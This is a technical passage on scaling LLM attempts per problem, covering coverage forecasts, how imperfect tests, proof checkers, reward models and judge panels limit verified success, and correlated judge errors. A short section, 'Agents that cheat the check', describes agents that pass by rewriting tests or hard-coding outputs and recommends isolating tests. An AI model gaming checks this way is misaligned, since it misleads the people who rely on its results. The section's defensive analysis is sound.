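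Two benchmarks can have exactly the same distribution of success counts at n = 64 attempts per problem but differ in how coverage grows with more attempts. In one example, the first benchmark has p, the chance that a single attempt solves a problem, spread evenly between zero and one. The share of problems unsolved after k attempts is then 1/(k + 1), a power law. In the second benchmark, p takes only a limited set of values, chosen so that the success counts match, and the unsolved share eventually falls exponentially. A researcher who makes 64 attempts per problem therefore cannot tell which benchmark they have, however many problems they test.

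In a calculation for Llama-3-70B-Instruct on MATH, results from 16 attempts per problem were compatible with anything from 0.003% to 7.6% of problems remaining unsolved after 1,000 attempts. With 64 attempts per problem, the range shrank to between 3.08% and 3.19%. These ranges assume that the distribution of success counts is known perfectly, so the real uncertainty is larger with only 128 problems. Still, for forecasts up to 1,000 attempts, going from 16 to 64 attempts per problem removed nearly all of the uncertainty that comes from having few attempts per problem.

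Iyengar found signs of a plateau among software agents by treating 175 systems that developers had submitted to SWE-bench Verified as 175 attempts at each of its 500 issues. None of the systems resolved 26 of the issues, so coverage stopped at 94.8%. This differs from running one agent 175 times, because the systems vary in quality and method. But that variety ought to increase coverage, which makes the 26 failures more notable.

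### Forecasting coverage from a few attempts

One way to forecast coverage at large k is to measure it at small k, fit a straight line on logarithmic axes and extend it. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) points out that ordinary regression is poorly suited to this because it assumes independent errors of equal size. The points on the line all come from the same attempts, so their errors are related, and some are much noisier than others.

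The power law may appear only when k, the number of attempts, is large. Suppose the true fraction of problems left unsolved after k attempts is 0.9/k + 0.05/k^0.2. Between one and ten attempts, the first term accounts for most of the failures, and the exponent appears to be 0.89. Extrapolating from this range to 10,000 attempts gives 0.03% unsolved. The true figure is 0.80%, because by then almost all of the failures come from the second term, whose exponent is 0.2.

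Schaeffer and colleagues instead fitted a distribution to the success rates of individual problems and estimated the exponent from its shape near zero. On synthetic data, where they knew the true exponent, their relative error was about a tenth of the error from the older straight-line method. The straight-line method needed between a hundred and ten thousand times as much sampling to reach the same accuracy.

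Kazdan and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, found that the method sorted success rates into bins in a way that put too much weight on very hard problems. On real data, it consistently predicted too little coverage at large k. They replaced the method with a beta-binomial fit, which finds the Beta distribution that makes the observed numbers of successes most likely. They also gave hard problems more attempts by always choosing the next problem from those with the fewest successes so far.

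With a total of 10,000 attempts across 128 MATH problems, or about 78 per problem, this method came closer than either older method to the coverage measured with 10,000 attempts per problem. It also came closer on CodeContests. On these datasets, the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from the extra attempts on hard problems and how much came from the better fit, but the extra attempts clearly helped in some of their simulations.

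Unlike Kazdan and colleagues, Iyengar found that the power law of Brown and colleagues predicted coverage better than a beta-binomial fit. Using 32 attempts per problem on MATH and CodeContests to predict coverage at up to 8,192 attempts, the power law had an average error of 2.6 percentage points, against 3.3 for the beta-binomial fit. The two studies fitted different power laws, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Kazdan and colleagues fitted a power law to coverage itself, which often predicted coverage above 100%. Iyengar used the formula of Brown and colleagues, which fits a power law to the logarithm of coverage and cannot exceed 100%.

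An error of three points can be a large part of what remains unsolved. Singh and Singh fitted a beta-binomial distribution to the results that 64 attempts per problem would give and compared its forecasts with estimates from the full data.

| Model and task | Forecast unsolved after 1,000 attempts | Estimate from 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MATH | 8.7% | 6.6% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, MATH | 4.3% | 3.0% |
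| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, CodeContests | 72.3% | 68.1% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, GSM8K | 0.001% | 0.21% |

The GSM8K forecast is only 0.2 points off in coverage, but its predicted failure rate is about two hundred times too low. The error comes from a single problem, which the model solved in 13 of 10,000 attempts. It solved each of the other 126 more than a fifth of the time. A smooth distribution that fits those 126 gives almost no probability to a problem as hard as the remaining one.

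Iyengar also forecast coverage for the SWE-bench systems from random samples of 4 to 32 systems. The Beta distribution did worst, with an average error of 3.8 points, because it allowed for too few unsolvable issues. The average error was 2.2 points for a more flexible distribution that can place some problems at exactly p = 0, and 1.9 points for the power law. However, the power law overestimated coverage at the largest number of attempts in every setting. Small samples of the oldest systems gave forecasts that were far too low with every method, because the later systems were much better.

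A few dozen attempts per problem are usually enough to predict, to within a few percentage points, the coverage the same model will reach on similar problems with up to about a hundred times as many attempts. They are much less useful for predicting how many attempts the last few problems will take. Even 10,000 attempts per problem cannot measure success rates much below 1 in 10,000, so nobody has tested these forecasts directly at a million attempts.

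### Dropping solved problems

A user with a verifier that recognises correct answers can stop attempting a problem as soon as the model solves it and use the remaining attempts on others. Meir and colleagues studied how best to do this when many problems share one budget.

Two rules for allocating attempts across problems were compared. Under the first, the model keeps trying one problem until it succeeds before moving to the next. Under the second, Reset-and-Discard (ReD), the model tries every problem once, drops the solved ones, and repeats with the rest. "Reset" here means moving on to another problem after a failure.

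The first rule does badly when α is below 1. The average number of attempts needed to solve a random problem is the failure rate after k attempts, summed over all k, and this sum is infinite when the failure rate falls as slowly as k^(−0.3). On a very long list of problems, the number solved after t total attempts then grows only as t^α. With α = 0.3, ten times as many attempts solve about twice as many problems. ReD avoids getting stuck because it would spend every attempt on a new problem if the list were inexhaustible, so it would solve problems at a constant rate equal to the model's accuracy.

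Moving on to another problem helps because each failure is evidence that the current problem is hard. In the Beta(0.3, 1) example, the first attempt at a random problem has a 23% chance of success. After ten failures, the next attempt has a 2.7% chance, and after a hundred it has a 0.3% chance. Meir and colleagues proved that switching after every attempt is the best policy if attempts are independent and the user does not know in advance which problems are easy.

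On SWE-bench Lite, the first rule needed 17 to 36 times as many attempts as ReD to reach the same coverage. Meir and colleagues calculated this for 266 of the 300 issues, using attempts that Brown and colleagues had released. To solve 10% of the issues, the first rule took 6,448 attempts and ReD took 182.

These savings are large mainly because the first rule is so wasteful. ReD's 182 attempts are fewer than one per issue, so by that point it had tried each issue at most once. A more ordinary comparison is with a fixed number of attempts at every problem. In the Beta(0.3, 1) example, ten rounds of ReD reach the same 55.9% coverage as ten attempts at every problem, but use an average of 6.1 attempts per problem. A hundred rounds use about 32 instead of 100. The saving is worthwhile and grows with k, but ReD doesn't make the hard problems any easier, and the coverage after k rounds is still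 exactly pass@k.

The rounds also give an estimate of the exponent that takes little compute. If p follows a Beta distribution, the number of unsolved problems divided by the number solved in the next round rises linearly with the round number, with slope 1/α. For Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, the first 15 rounds gave α = 0.34, the same value Meir and colleagues got from coverage at much larger k. For the SWE-bench Lite attempts, they estimated α = 0.12 directly from the coverage curve. At that exponent, halving the failures would take more than 300 times as many attempts, with or without ReD.

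## Tests and proof checkers, and the limit set by wrong answers that pass

A system can drop a problem once the model has solved it only if a verifier can recognize a correct answer. Real verifiers sometimes reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. The true positive rate, τ, is the probability that the verifier accepts a correct answer, and the false positive rate, f, is the probability that it accepts a wrong one. A perfect verifier has τ = 1 and f = 0. If the tests for a sorting program contain only positive numbers, f is above zero, because a program that mishandles negative numbers can still pass.

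More attempts can make up for a verifier that rejects correct answers, but not for one that accepts wrong answers. Suppose each attempt at a problem is correct with probability p = 0.1, and the verifier rejects half of the correct answers but never accepts a wrong one. Ten attempts then produce an accepted correct answer 40% of the time, compared with 65% with a perfect verifier. Twenty attempts produce one 64% of the time, so the false negatives roughly double the number of attempts needed but do no other harm. An accepted wrong answer is worse because the system can't distinguish it from a correct one.

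*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) analyses a system that keeps drawing answers until the verifier accepts one. It needs 1/s draws on average, where s is the probability that the verifier accepts a given draw. In the example above, that means 10 draws with a perfect verifier and 20 with the one that rejects half of the correct answers. With a verifier that accepts 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, the system would need about seven draws, but about a third of accepted answers would be wrong.

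False negatives do more damage when there are few attempts. Iyengar examined a software agent's edits on SWE-bench Verified and a language model's estimate of the probability that each edit was correct. With one attempt per issue, submitting every edit solved 32.5% of issues. Submitting only the edits with an estimated probability of at least 0.5 solved 25.1%, because the filter rejected correct edits and there were no further attempts to replace them.

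### The success formula and its ceiling

Iyengar gives an exact formula for how often the submitted answer is correct. Let a = τp be the probability that an attempt is correct and the verifier accepts it. The probability that an attempt is wrong and the verifier accepts it is f(1 − p), so the total probability of acceptance is

s = a + f(1 − p)

Suppose the system submits the first answer that the verifier accepts. That answer is correct with probability a/s, whether it came on the second attempt or the two-hundredth. The chance that the verifier accepts at least one of N attempts is 1 − (1 − s)^N. Multiplying the two gives

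verified success = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The same formula holds if the system makes all N attempts and picks at random among the accepted ones, since this is the same as shuffling the attempts and taking the first accepted one. It holds only for independent attempts at a single problem, and a run with no accepted answer counts as a failure. For a benchmark, we average it over the problems.

As N grows, the second factor approaches one, so verified success approaches a/s, the precision ceiling. The table uses τ = 0.95 and f = 0.05.

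| Attempts | Coverage, p = 0.10 | Verified success, p = 0.10 | Coverage, p = 0.01 | Verified success, p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 9.5% | 1.0% | 0.95% |
| 10 | 65.1% | 52.8% | 9.6% | 7.3% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 67.9% | 63.4% | 16.1% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 67.9% | almost 100% | 16.1% |

The verifier's errors hardly matter with one attempt. With a hundred attempts at the harder problem, the model produces at least one correct answer 63% of the time, but the system submits a correct answer only 16% of the time.

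Among accepted answers, the ratio of correct to wrong is τp to f(1 − p), so the verifier multiplies the odds of being correct by τ/f, which is 19 here. At p = 0.10, the odds rise from 1 to 9 to 19 to 9, so 68% of accepted answers are correct. At p = 0.01, they rise from 1 to 99 to 19 to 99, so only 16% are correct. Rejecting correct answers reduces τ and therefore lowers the ceiling, unless f is zero, in which case it is harmless in the long run.

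To reach a ceiling of 90% at p = 0.01, the verifier could accept only about one wrong answer in 940. At p = 0.0001, it could accept only about one in 95,000. Sampling thousands of attempts helps most on problems like these, which are also the ones that require an extremely accurate verifier.

A forecast of coverage can therefore predict results poorly. Iyengar fitted a power law to coverage and used it to predict verified success with real verifiers, and the predictions were off by 6 to 24 percentage points.

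### Weak models and thin tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python tasks with limited tests. Other researchers had already written more thorough test suites for the same tasks, called HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests as the verifier and the extended suites as the ground truth, so a program that passed the first and failed the second was a false positive. Each model wrote at least 200 programs per task for HumanEval+ and 50 for MBPP+. One weak model, Command Light, wrote 1,000 per HumanEval+ task because, with fewer, too many tasks had no passing program.

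One HumanEval task asks for the positive numbers in a list. The CodeGen-6B model wrote a program that found them but also converted each one to a whole number. The program passed the original tests because they used only whole numbers, but failed the extended tests, which included decimals. Other false positives failed on an empty list or timed out on larger inputs. The false positives also tended to be worse code in other ways, following instructions about variable names, comments and line length less often than correct programs did.

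For each model, the researchers calculated what share of the programs that passed the original tests were correct. This share is the accuracy the model would reach with unlimited attempts, and it rose almost linearly with the model's accuracy on a single attempt. For some weak models, it was lower than the single-attempt accuracy of GPT-4o, the strongest model in the study. Those models could not match GPT-4o on these tasks using the original tests, no matter how many attempts they made.

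Stroebl and colleagues use "false positive rate" for the share of passing programs that are wrong, whereas f is the share of wrong programs that pass. Iyengar calculated f from the same released programs and found that it rises with ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small early open model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the ranking by accuracy was almost identical to the ranking by f. Iyengar presents this as a replication, but the rate that Stroebl and colleagues measured is a different quantity, which falls as ability rises.

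Both findings can be true. Suppose a weak model writes a correct program 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, while a strong model writes a correct program 87% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass. If all correct programs pass, about 12% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with about 4% of the strong model's. The weak model's wrong programs pass far less often, but it writes so many more of them that they make up a larger share of its passing programs.

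This changes the explanation of the result, but the limit remains. Stroebl and colleagues suggest that weaker models write fragile programs that pass because the tests have gaps, perhaps because these models understand the tasks less well. Iyengar's figures are evidence against this. More likely, a strong model's wrong programs are often nearly right and fail only on unusual inputs, which thin tests leave out. Iyengar recommends measuring a verifier's error rates again whenever the model that writes the answers changes.

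### When a wrong answer does harm

If the system picks at random among accepted answers, verified success never falls as the number of attempts grows. If it picks the highest-scoring answer instead, more attempts can make the result worse. Even with random selection, more attempts lead to more wrong submissions on problems where the system would otherwise have submitted nothing. In software, a program that passes its tests but contains a hidden fault may do more harm than no program.

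Stroebl and colleagues calculated how many attempts are worth making when wrong programs can pass the tests. They gave a correct submission a value of 1, a wrong one a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8, and no submission a value of 0. They replayed their 200 programs per HumanEval task in 1,000 random orders, submitting the first program that passed. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models shown. With a high enough penalty, the best limit was zero. These limits exclude the cost of running the model.

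Their simplified model of Llama 3.1 8B shows why the best number is so low. It treats 58% of the tasks as easy, with an 87% chance of success per attempt, and 42% as hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. For each attempt, the table gives the share of all tasks on which that attempt leads to a correct or a wrong submission.

| Attempt | Correct submissions added | Wrong submissions added |
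|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% |
| 2 | 8.5% | 6.1% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.5% |

The first attempt settles most of the easy tasks, so nearly all the remaining tasks are hard, and on a hard task a passing program is wrong 63% of the time. If a wrong submission does as much harm as a correct one does good, the best limit is two attempts per task. With twice the harm, the best limit is one attempt, and with ten times the harm, it is best to make none. With unlimited attempts, the model would end up with correct programs for 72% of the tasks and wrong ones for the other 28%.

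This pattern was weaker for the Code Llama and Command models. Their share of wrong programs among submissions rose much more gradually with the number of attempts, so the best limit on attempts was much higher when mistakes did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues could find no intuitive reason for the difference. They also had no data on how much harm a hidden fault does in real use, and the best limit depends heavily on that.

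### How much better tests would help

People can raise the ceiling to some extent by writing better tests. Using HumanEval+ as the verifier would catch every false positive that Stroebl and colleagues counted. In the earlier example with p = 0.01, cutting f from 5% to 0.5% would raise the ceiling from 16% to 66%.

Stroebl and colleagues report that poorly tested tasks largely account for the gap between weak and strong models, but such tasks were common. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval+ tasks in the analysis and 128 of the 321 MBPP+ tasks, more than a tenth of the passing programs were wrong.

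The distribution of errors across problems matters as much as their average rate. Suppose again that p is 0.01 and τ is 0.95 on every problem. If f is 5% on every problem, the ceiling is 16%. If f is zero on 19 out of 20 problems and 100% on the last, the average is still 5%, but the ceiling is about 95%. In the second case, somebody could find and repair the one useless test suite.

The real tests that Iyengar examined on CodeContests look more like the second case. Iyengar ran 80,403 programs by three models against the example tests in the problem statements, then against the full set of tests. The example tests accepted no wrong programs on most problems, but on a few they accepted many. None of the three models ever solved most of the problems, and this caused most of the failures, so better tests would add little until coverage improved.

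Benchmarks come with tests written by people who know the right answer, but a programmer who asks a model for new code rarely has any. A model can write the tests, as in CodeMonkeys, but they may contain the same misunderstanding as the program, or reject correct work because it lacks something nobody asked for. Stroebl and colleagues expected model-written tests to add false negatives and thought they might widen the gap between weak and strong models, but did not try them.

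### Tests that are wrong

Even carefully made benchmarks contain faulty tests. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite had flaky test suites, which can give different results for the same program on different runs. Some of these suites occasionally failed the benchmark's reference solution. Two of the problems involve Python sets, whose elements have no fixed order. The reference solutions sort the elements, but some model-written repairs do not, and those pass only when the elements happen to come out in the order the test expects.

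Repeated sampling makes it more likely that a faulty repair will pass flaky tests by luck. If each faulty repair has a 50% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten will pass is 99.9%. Running the tests again takes little extra work and helps prevent this, because the same repair would have only a 3% chance of passing five independent runs. Flaky tests do not explain the rise in coverage that Brown and colleagues reported on SWE-bench Lite, because the rise looked similar after they removed the issues with flaky tests.

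On CodeContests, the main fault is that the tests reject correct programs. For 122 of the problems, the dataset includes Python programs that it lists as correct. Brown and colleagues ran these programs against the tests, and for 35 of the 122 problems at least one program failed. Some problems allow several right outputs, but the tests accept only one. Other tests were made by automatically altering existing inputs, which sometimes produced inputs that the problem doesn't allow, such as a zero where the number must be positive.

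A model that cannot see those tests has to solve the problem and also happen to print the expected output. If one correct program in ten prints it, τ is 0.1 and the search takes about ten times as long. Brown and colleagues also used these tests to decide which attempts counted as correct, so their coverage figures for CodeContests probably understate what the models could do.

The extended test suites that Stroebl and colleagues treated as ground truth also had faults. The maintainers of MBPP+ had already removed 21 broken tasks from the original 399. Stroebl and colleagues dropped another 28 because every program that passed the original tests, from every model, failed the extended ones. The usual cause was a comparison function that crashed on large numbers. They dropped 29 more because some programs passed the extended tests but failed the original ones. Together, these exclusions removed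 about a fifth of the tasks.

### Agents that cheat the check

An agent that can edit files and run commands can also pass without solving the problem, by rewriting a failing test or hard-coding the expected outputs. Adding more tests helps little if the agent can change those too. A better defence is to keep the tests out of the agent's reach and run them on a clean copy of the code.

Even occasional cheating can lower the ceiling on accuracy for hard problems. Consider an agent that solves a problem honestly in 1% of its attempts, with a check that accepts every cheat but no other wrong answer. If the agent cheats in another 1% of its attempts, half of the answers that pass are cheats, so the ceiling is 50%. The ceiling falls to 20% if it cheats in 4% of its attempts, and to about 2% if it cheats in half of them. A check that caught some of the cheats would raise these ceilings, but even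 if an agent rarely cheats on average, most of its passing answers can still be cheats on problems it almost never solves.

### Proof checkers

A proof checker comes closest to a perfect verifier. Lean, the language of the MiniF2F-MATH proofs, is both a programming language and a system for writing proofs. *Lean*, a set of slides by its creator, Leo de Moura, defines a number n as odd if n = 2k + 1 for some k. To prove that 3 is odd, the user supplies k = 1, and Lean confirms that 3 = 2 × 1 + 1. A compact program called the kernel checks every small step of a long proof, so users have to trust only the kernel. They can also export a proof and have a separate program check it again.

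Because f is practically zero, the precision ceiling disappears. Lean also accepts any complete and valid proof unless checking it takes too long, so τ is close to one and verified success is nearly the same as coverage. If only one of a model's 10,000 attempts is a valid proof, Lean can identify it without anyone reading the failed attempts.

However, the checker certifies only the formal statement. If somebody had mistyped the definition above as n = 2k, Lean would accept a proof that 4 is odd. In a comment on *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026), a post on John D. Cook's blog, a reader pointed out that formal verification can show that people proved what they wrote down, but not that they wrote down the right thing. The reader added that this gap narrows in practice when proofs are easier to produce, because people can revise a statement and try again.

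Repeated sampling is more reliable when the formal statement is fixed before the search begins. In MiniF2F-MATH the statements are written in advance, so all 10,000 attempts are at the same theorem. If each attempt also had to translate the problem from English, some translations would mistakenly be easier than the original. Others might contain contradictory assumptions, from which anything can be proved. Attempts with these faults would be more likely to pass, so wrong answers would again limit the gains from more sampling. An expert can prevent this by settling the statement beforehand, which usually means reading a page or less instead of a whole proof.

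### 722 manuscripts in one day

Without formal proofs, people have to check the mathematics. In February 2026 OpenAI tried an unreleased model on First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that the correctness of solutions to these problems is hard to establish without expert review. In August the company avoided this difficulty by releasing solutions to ten long-open problems, each with a complete Lean proof. According to Quartz (2026), the code released with the 249-page manuscript contained no uses of "sorry", which marks a missing step in a Lean proof.

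By October, results were coming out faster than they were being checked. On October 6 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts reporting solutions or progress on 372 problems. The Xena Project, a blog about computer-checked mathematics, reported that about 45% of the manuscripts, or roughly 325, came with proof code that a computer could check. That is far more than the ten in August, but it leaves about 400 that somebody has to read.

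OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to a single sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. A proof checker would have rejected the faulty step. The withdrawn manuscripts make up 0.4% of the 722, but this is a poor estimate of the overall error rate because it includes only errors found within a day. The case also shows that errors can spread when manuscripts build on one another, so such manuscripts should not be counted as independent successes.

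TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the model received about 4,000 problems, so the release is not an example of drawing thousands of answers to one problem. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported that most of the problems took a single prompt. We can't infer from this how much computation each result took, because a single prompt can start a long run with many internal attempts. But it does show that producing each manuscript took little human effort compared with the days or weeks that a specialist may need to check one.

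## Votes, reward models and AI judges as verifiers

Most questions have no tests, and few have a formal statement for a proof checker to use. A system that has drawn a hundred answers to such a question can still choose the most common one or have a model judge them. Both methods often fail to select a correct answer when the samples contain one, which leaves a generation–verification gap, defined as coverage minus verified success.

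### Majority voting

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, needs no judge. A program extracts the final answer from each attempt and returns the most frequent one. This works for numbers and multiple-choice letters but rarely for essays or programs, because two correct ones hardly ever match exactly.

A vote among many attempts usually picks the model's most common answer, even when that answer is wrong. Suppose the right answer appears in 40% of attempts, the most common wrong answer in 30%, and all others are rare. A vote among a hundred attempts is then right about 88% of the time. If we swap the two percentages, the vote is right only about 12% of the time, while a single attempt is right 30% of the time.

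With unlimited attempts, the accuracy of voting is the share of problems for which the model's most common answer is correct. A correct answer that turns up once in a hundred attempts counts towards coverage, but it can't win a vote unless every wrong answer is even rarer. Past the first hundred or so attempts, most of the growth in coverage comes from rare correct answers like this, which don't improve voting accuracy.

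### Reward models

A reward model reads a problem and a complete answer and outputs a single number, which should be higher for better answers. Developers usually start with a language model and train it on labelled answers. Cobbe and colleagues labelled each solution right or wrong. Another common method uses pairs of answers in which one is better. If the better answer gets score s₁ and the other s₀, training reduces the loss

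log(1 + exp(s₀ − s₁))

This is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 0.05 when the better answer leads by three. Only the difference matters, so a score of 2 from one reward model can't be compared with a 2 from another. (Some reward models score each step of a solution, which is useful in tree search.)

A reward model can in principle pick out an answer that appears once in 10,000 attempts, but only if it scores that answer above all the wrong ones. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* that reward models also learn irrelevant preferences, such as a preference for longer answers.

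In 2024 Brown and colleagues tested three ways of choosing among up to 10,000 answers to each of 128 MATH problems: taking a plain vote, picking the answer with the highest reward-model score, and taking a vote weighted by those scores. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 answers to 98.44% with 10,000. Over the same range, the success rate of the method that improved most rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. The extra answers therefore added about twenty problems to coverage, but that method solved only about one more, and its generation–verification gap grew from 42 to 57 points.

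Systems that accept every answer scoring above a fixed threshold need a new threshold when the generator changes. Iyengar compared wrong MATH-500 answers from Llama models with 8 and 70 billion weights. With a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often. After Iyengar reset the threshold so that 90% of each Llama model's correct answers passed, only 9 did. A stronger model's wrong programs also pass more often when tests cover few cases, but this can't be corrected the same way because test suites have no threshold to reset.

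### Judges that reason in writing

A language model can also check an answer in writing before giving a verdict. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, studied judges that go through a solution step by step and then answer whether it is correct. The score is the probability the judge assigns to the word "Yes". Because each written check is a random draw, the system can average the scores from several checks of the same solution.

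An ordinary model can check solutions when prompted, but training helps small models a great deal. To produce training examples, Singhi and colleagues gave GPT-4o the correct solution and a model's attempt, and had it write a check of the attempt. They kept only the checks that reached the right verdict, balanced the numbers of "Yes" and "No" verdicts, and fine-tuned a small model on them. The resulting judge works without seeing the correct solution. A prompted judge needed up to 16 times as much computation to reach the same accuracy.

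It is convenient to have a model check its own answers, but a model that misreads a question while solving it may well misread it again while checking. Saad-Falcon and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B write 100 answers per question and chose among them by self-verification. On each of four benchmarks, the chosen answers were within 0.6 points of the accuracy of a single answer. Singhi and colleagues got better results with the same model. With enough checks per solution, self-verification beat voting by 1.7% on MATH, but it took 64 times as much computation.

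### Combining many weak verifiers

Saad-Falcon and colleagues built Weaver, which combines 33 open reward models and judges with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The simplest method, averaging their scores, gives poor verifiers as much influence as good ones. Accuracy differed by as much as 37.5 points depending on which verifier was used to pick the answers. When every answer was labelled, weights fitted to those labels beat the plain average by up to 11.2 points. When only 1% of the data was labelled, accuracy fell by an average of 20.1%.

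Weaver needs few labels because it estimates each verifier's accuracy from how often the verifiers agree. It first turns every score into a vote to accept or reject. Let π be the share of answers that are correct, and let τ_i and f_i be the probabilities that verifier i accepts a correct and a wrong answer. Now assume that the verifiers err independently: among answers that are all correct, or all wrong, one verifier's vote carries no information about another's. Then

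P(i and j both accept) = π·τ_i·τ_j + (1 − π)·f_i·f_j

Anyone can measure the left side without knowing which answers are correct. Subtracting the product of the two verifiers' overall acceptance rates gives their covariance:

Cov(i, j) = π(1 − π)(τ_i − f_i)(τ_j − f_j)

Three verifiers are enough to solve for the accuracies. Suppose half of the answers are correct, and the covariances are 0.12 for verifiers 1 and 2, 0.04 for 1 and 3, and 0.03 for 2 and 3. Then 0.12 × 0.04 / 0.03 = 0.16, which must equal 0.25 × (τ₁ − f₁)². So τ₁ − f₁ is 0.8, meaning verifier 1 accepts correct answers 80 percentage points more often than wrong ones. The same calculation gives 0.6 for verifier 2 and 0.2 for verifier 3. Weaver uses many more than three verifiers, so it finds the rates that best fit all the equations together.

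Agreement alone doesn't show whether a group of verifiers is good or always backwards, because reversing every verdict leaves the agreement unchanged. Weaver therefore discards low-quality verifiers and assumes that most of the rest are better than chance.

The estimated rates determine the weights. As with a single verifier, a vote to accept multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by τ_i/f_i, and a vote to reject multiplies them by (1 − τ_i)/(1 − f_i). If a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, its acceptance multiplies the odds by 9 and its rejection divides them by 9. For a verifier with rates of 60% and 40%, the factor is 1.5, so it takes acceptances from six such verifiers to outweigh one rejection by the first.

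Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested Weaver on MATH-500, GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) and two sets from MMLU, a collection of exam questions. Llama 3.3 70B generated the answers.

| Method | Answers per question | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1 | 68.4% |
| Plain average of ten leading reward models | 100 | 69.1% |
| Majority vote | 100 | 72.2% |
| Leading single reward model | 100 | 72.7% |
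| Weaver | 100 | 87.7% |
| Coverage | 100 | 91.9% |

Weaver's accuracy was 4.2 points below coverage, compared with 19.7 points for voting. When at least one of the hundred answers was correct, Weaver selected a correct one about 95% of the time.

Weaver still needs a few labels to estimate π and to set the score threshold for a vote to accept. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, it averaged 79.0%. Labels for 1% of the data raised this to 84.5%, and labels for 5% raised it to 87.5%.

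Weaver's result on science questions may not carry over to other data. It reached 72.1% accuracy on GPQA Diamond. Iyengar used the scores that Weaver's developers had released for a larger set of GPQA questions, with answers from the older Llama 3.1 70B, and choosing the highest-scoring answer gave only about 43%. A single call to a randomly chosen judge did better, at 46% to 49%. On MATH-500, Weaver's scores did much better than the judges, at 86% to 93% against about 81%. The different questions and generator may explain some of the drop on GPQA, but it would still be sensible to test Weaver on a new task before using it.

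Running 33 verifiers on every answer takes a lot of compute, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a model with 400 million weights to predict Weaver's combined score. On GPQA Diamond, this model kept 98.2% of Weaver's accuracy and added 0.57% to the compute used to write the answers. They trained it on 80% of the data and tested it on the rest, so the result shows that a small model can learn to judge one kind of question, which is easier than judging answers in general.

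### Shared blind spots

Two judges that tend to accept the same wrong answers agree more often than independent judges would. Weaver's equations treat the extra agreement as a sign of accuracy, so they can give too much weight to judges that share a misconception.

Iyengar's data show that real judges share such errors. The eight judges in the Weaver release accepted wrong MATH-500 answers 50.7% of the time on average. If they had erred independently at that rate, about 15% of the wrong answers would have been accepted by at least six judges. In fact, at least six judges accepted the same wrong answer for a third of the 11,015 wrong answers.

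The effective number of judges expresses how much independent information a panel provides. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, it is

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The correct label was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen. With a correlation of φ = 0.391, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

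On Kohli's main dataset, a vote among nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. If the judges had made errors independently at the same individual rates, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the vote by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. People often disagree about these sentences, so some of the judges' errors may be reasonable interpretations. But Kohli also found an effective number of 2.0 independent judges on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two answers.

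Using different kinds of models as judges makes their errors somewhat less correlated. According to *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), two judges that differed only in the random seed of their training had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. A panel of ten open judges was equivalent to 3.51 independent ones.

Kohli found that weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors, even when the weights came from the correct labels. Kohli's judges were all of similar quality, with error rates between 28% and 36%. Weaver's verifiers varied far more, so it could make large gains by giving most of the weight to the good ones. No weighting can recover the right answer when all the judges make the same mistake, as all nine of Kohli's did on 51 of 1,000 items.

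### When asking more judges lowers precision

Suppose a system calls k judges on each answer and accepts the answer if most of them do. Let T_k be the probability that it accepts a correct answer and F_k the probability that it accepts a wrong one. If each attempt is correct with probability p, the precision ceiling is

p·T_k / (p·T_k + (1 − p)·F_k)

Iyengar proved that using k judges instead of one lowers this ceiling exactly when

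F_k / F_1 > T_k / T_1

Adding judges lowers precision when it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct answers.

In Iyengar's example, 60% of wrong answers are persuasive, and each judge accepts these with probability 0.75. Each judge accepts the other 40% with probability 0.05. One judge therefore accepts 47% of wrong answers, while a very large panel accepts 60%, because the majority accepts every persuasive answer and rejects the rest. If every judge accepts the same 90% of correct answers, the panel also accepts 90% of them. With p = 0.4, the ceiling on accuracy then falls from 56% with one judge to 50% with a very large panel.

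A panel can accept more wrong answers without losing precision. If each judge instead accepts every correct answer with probability 0.6, a large panel accepts nearly all of them. The panel still accepts 60% of wrong answers, but the ceiling on precision rises from 46% to 53%.
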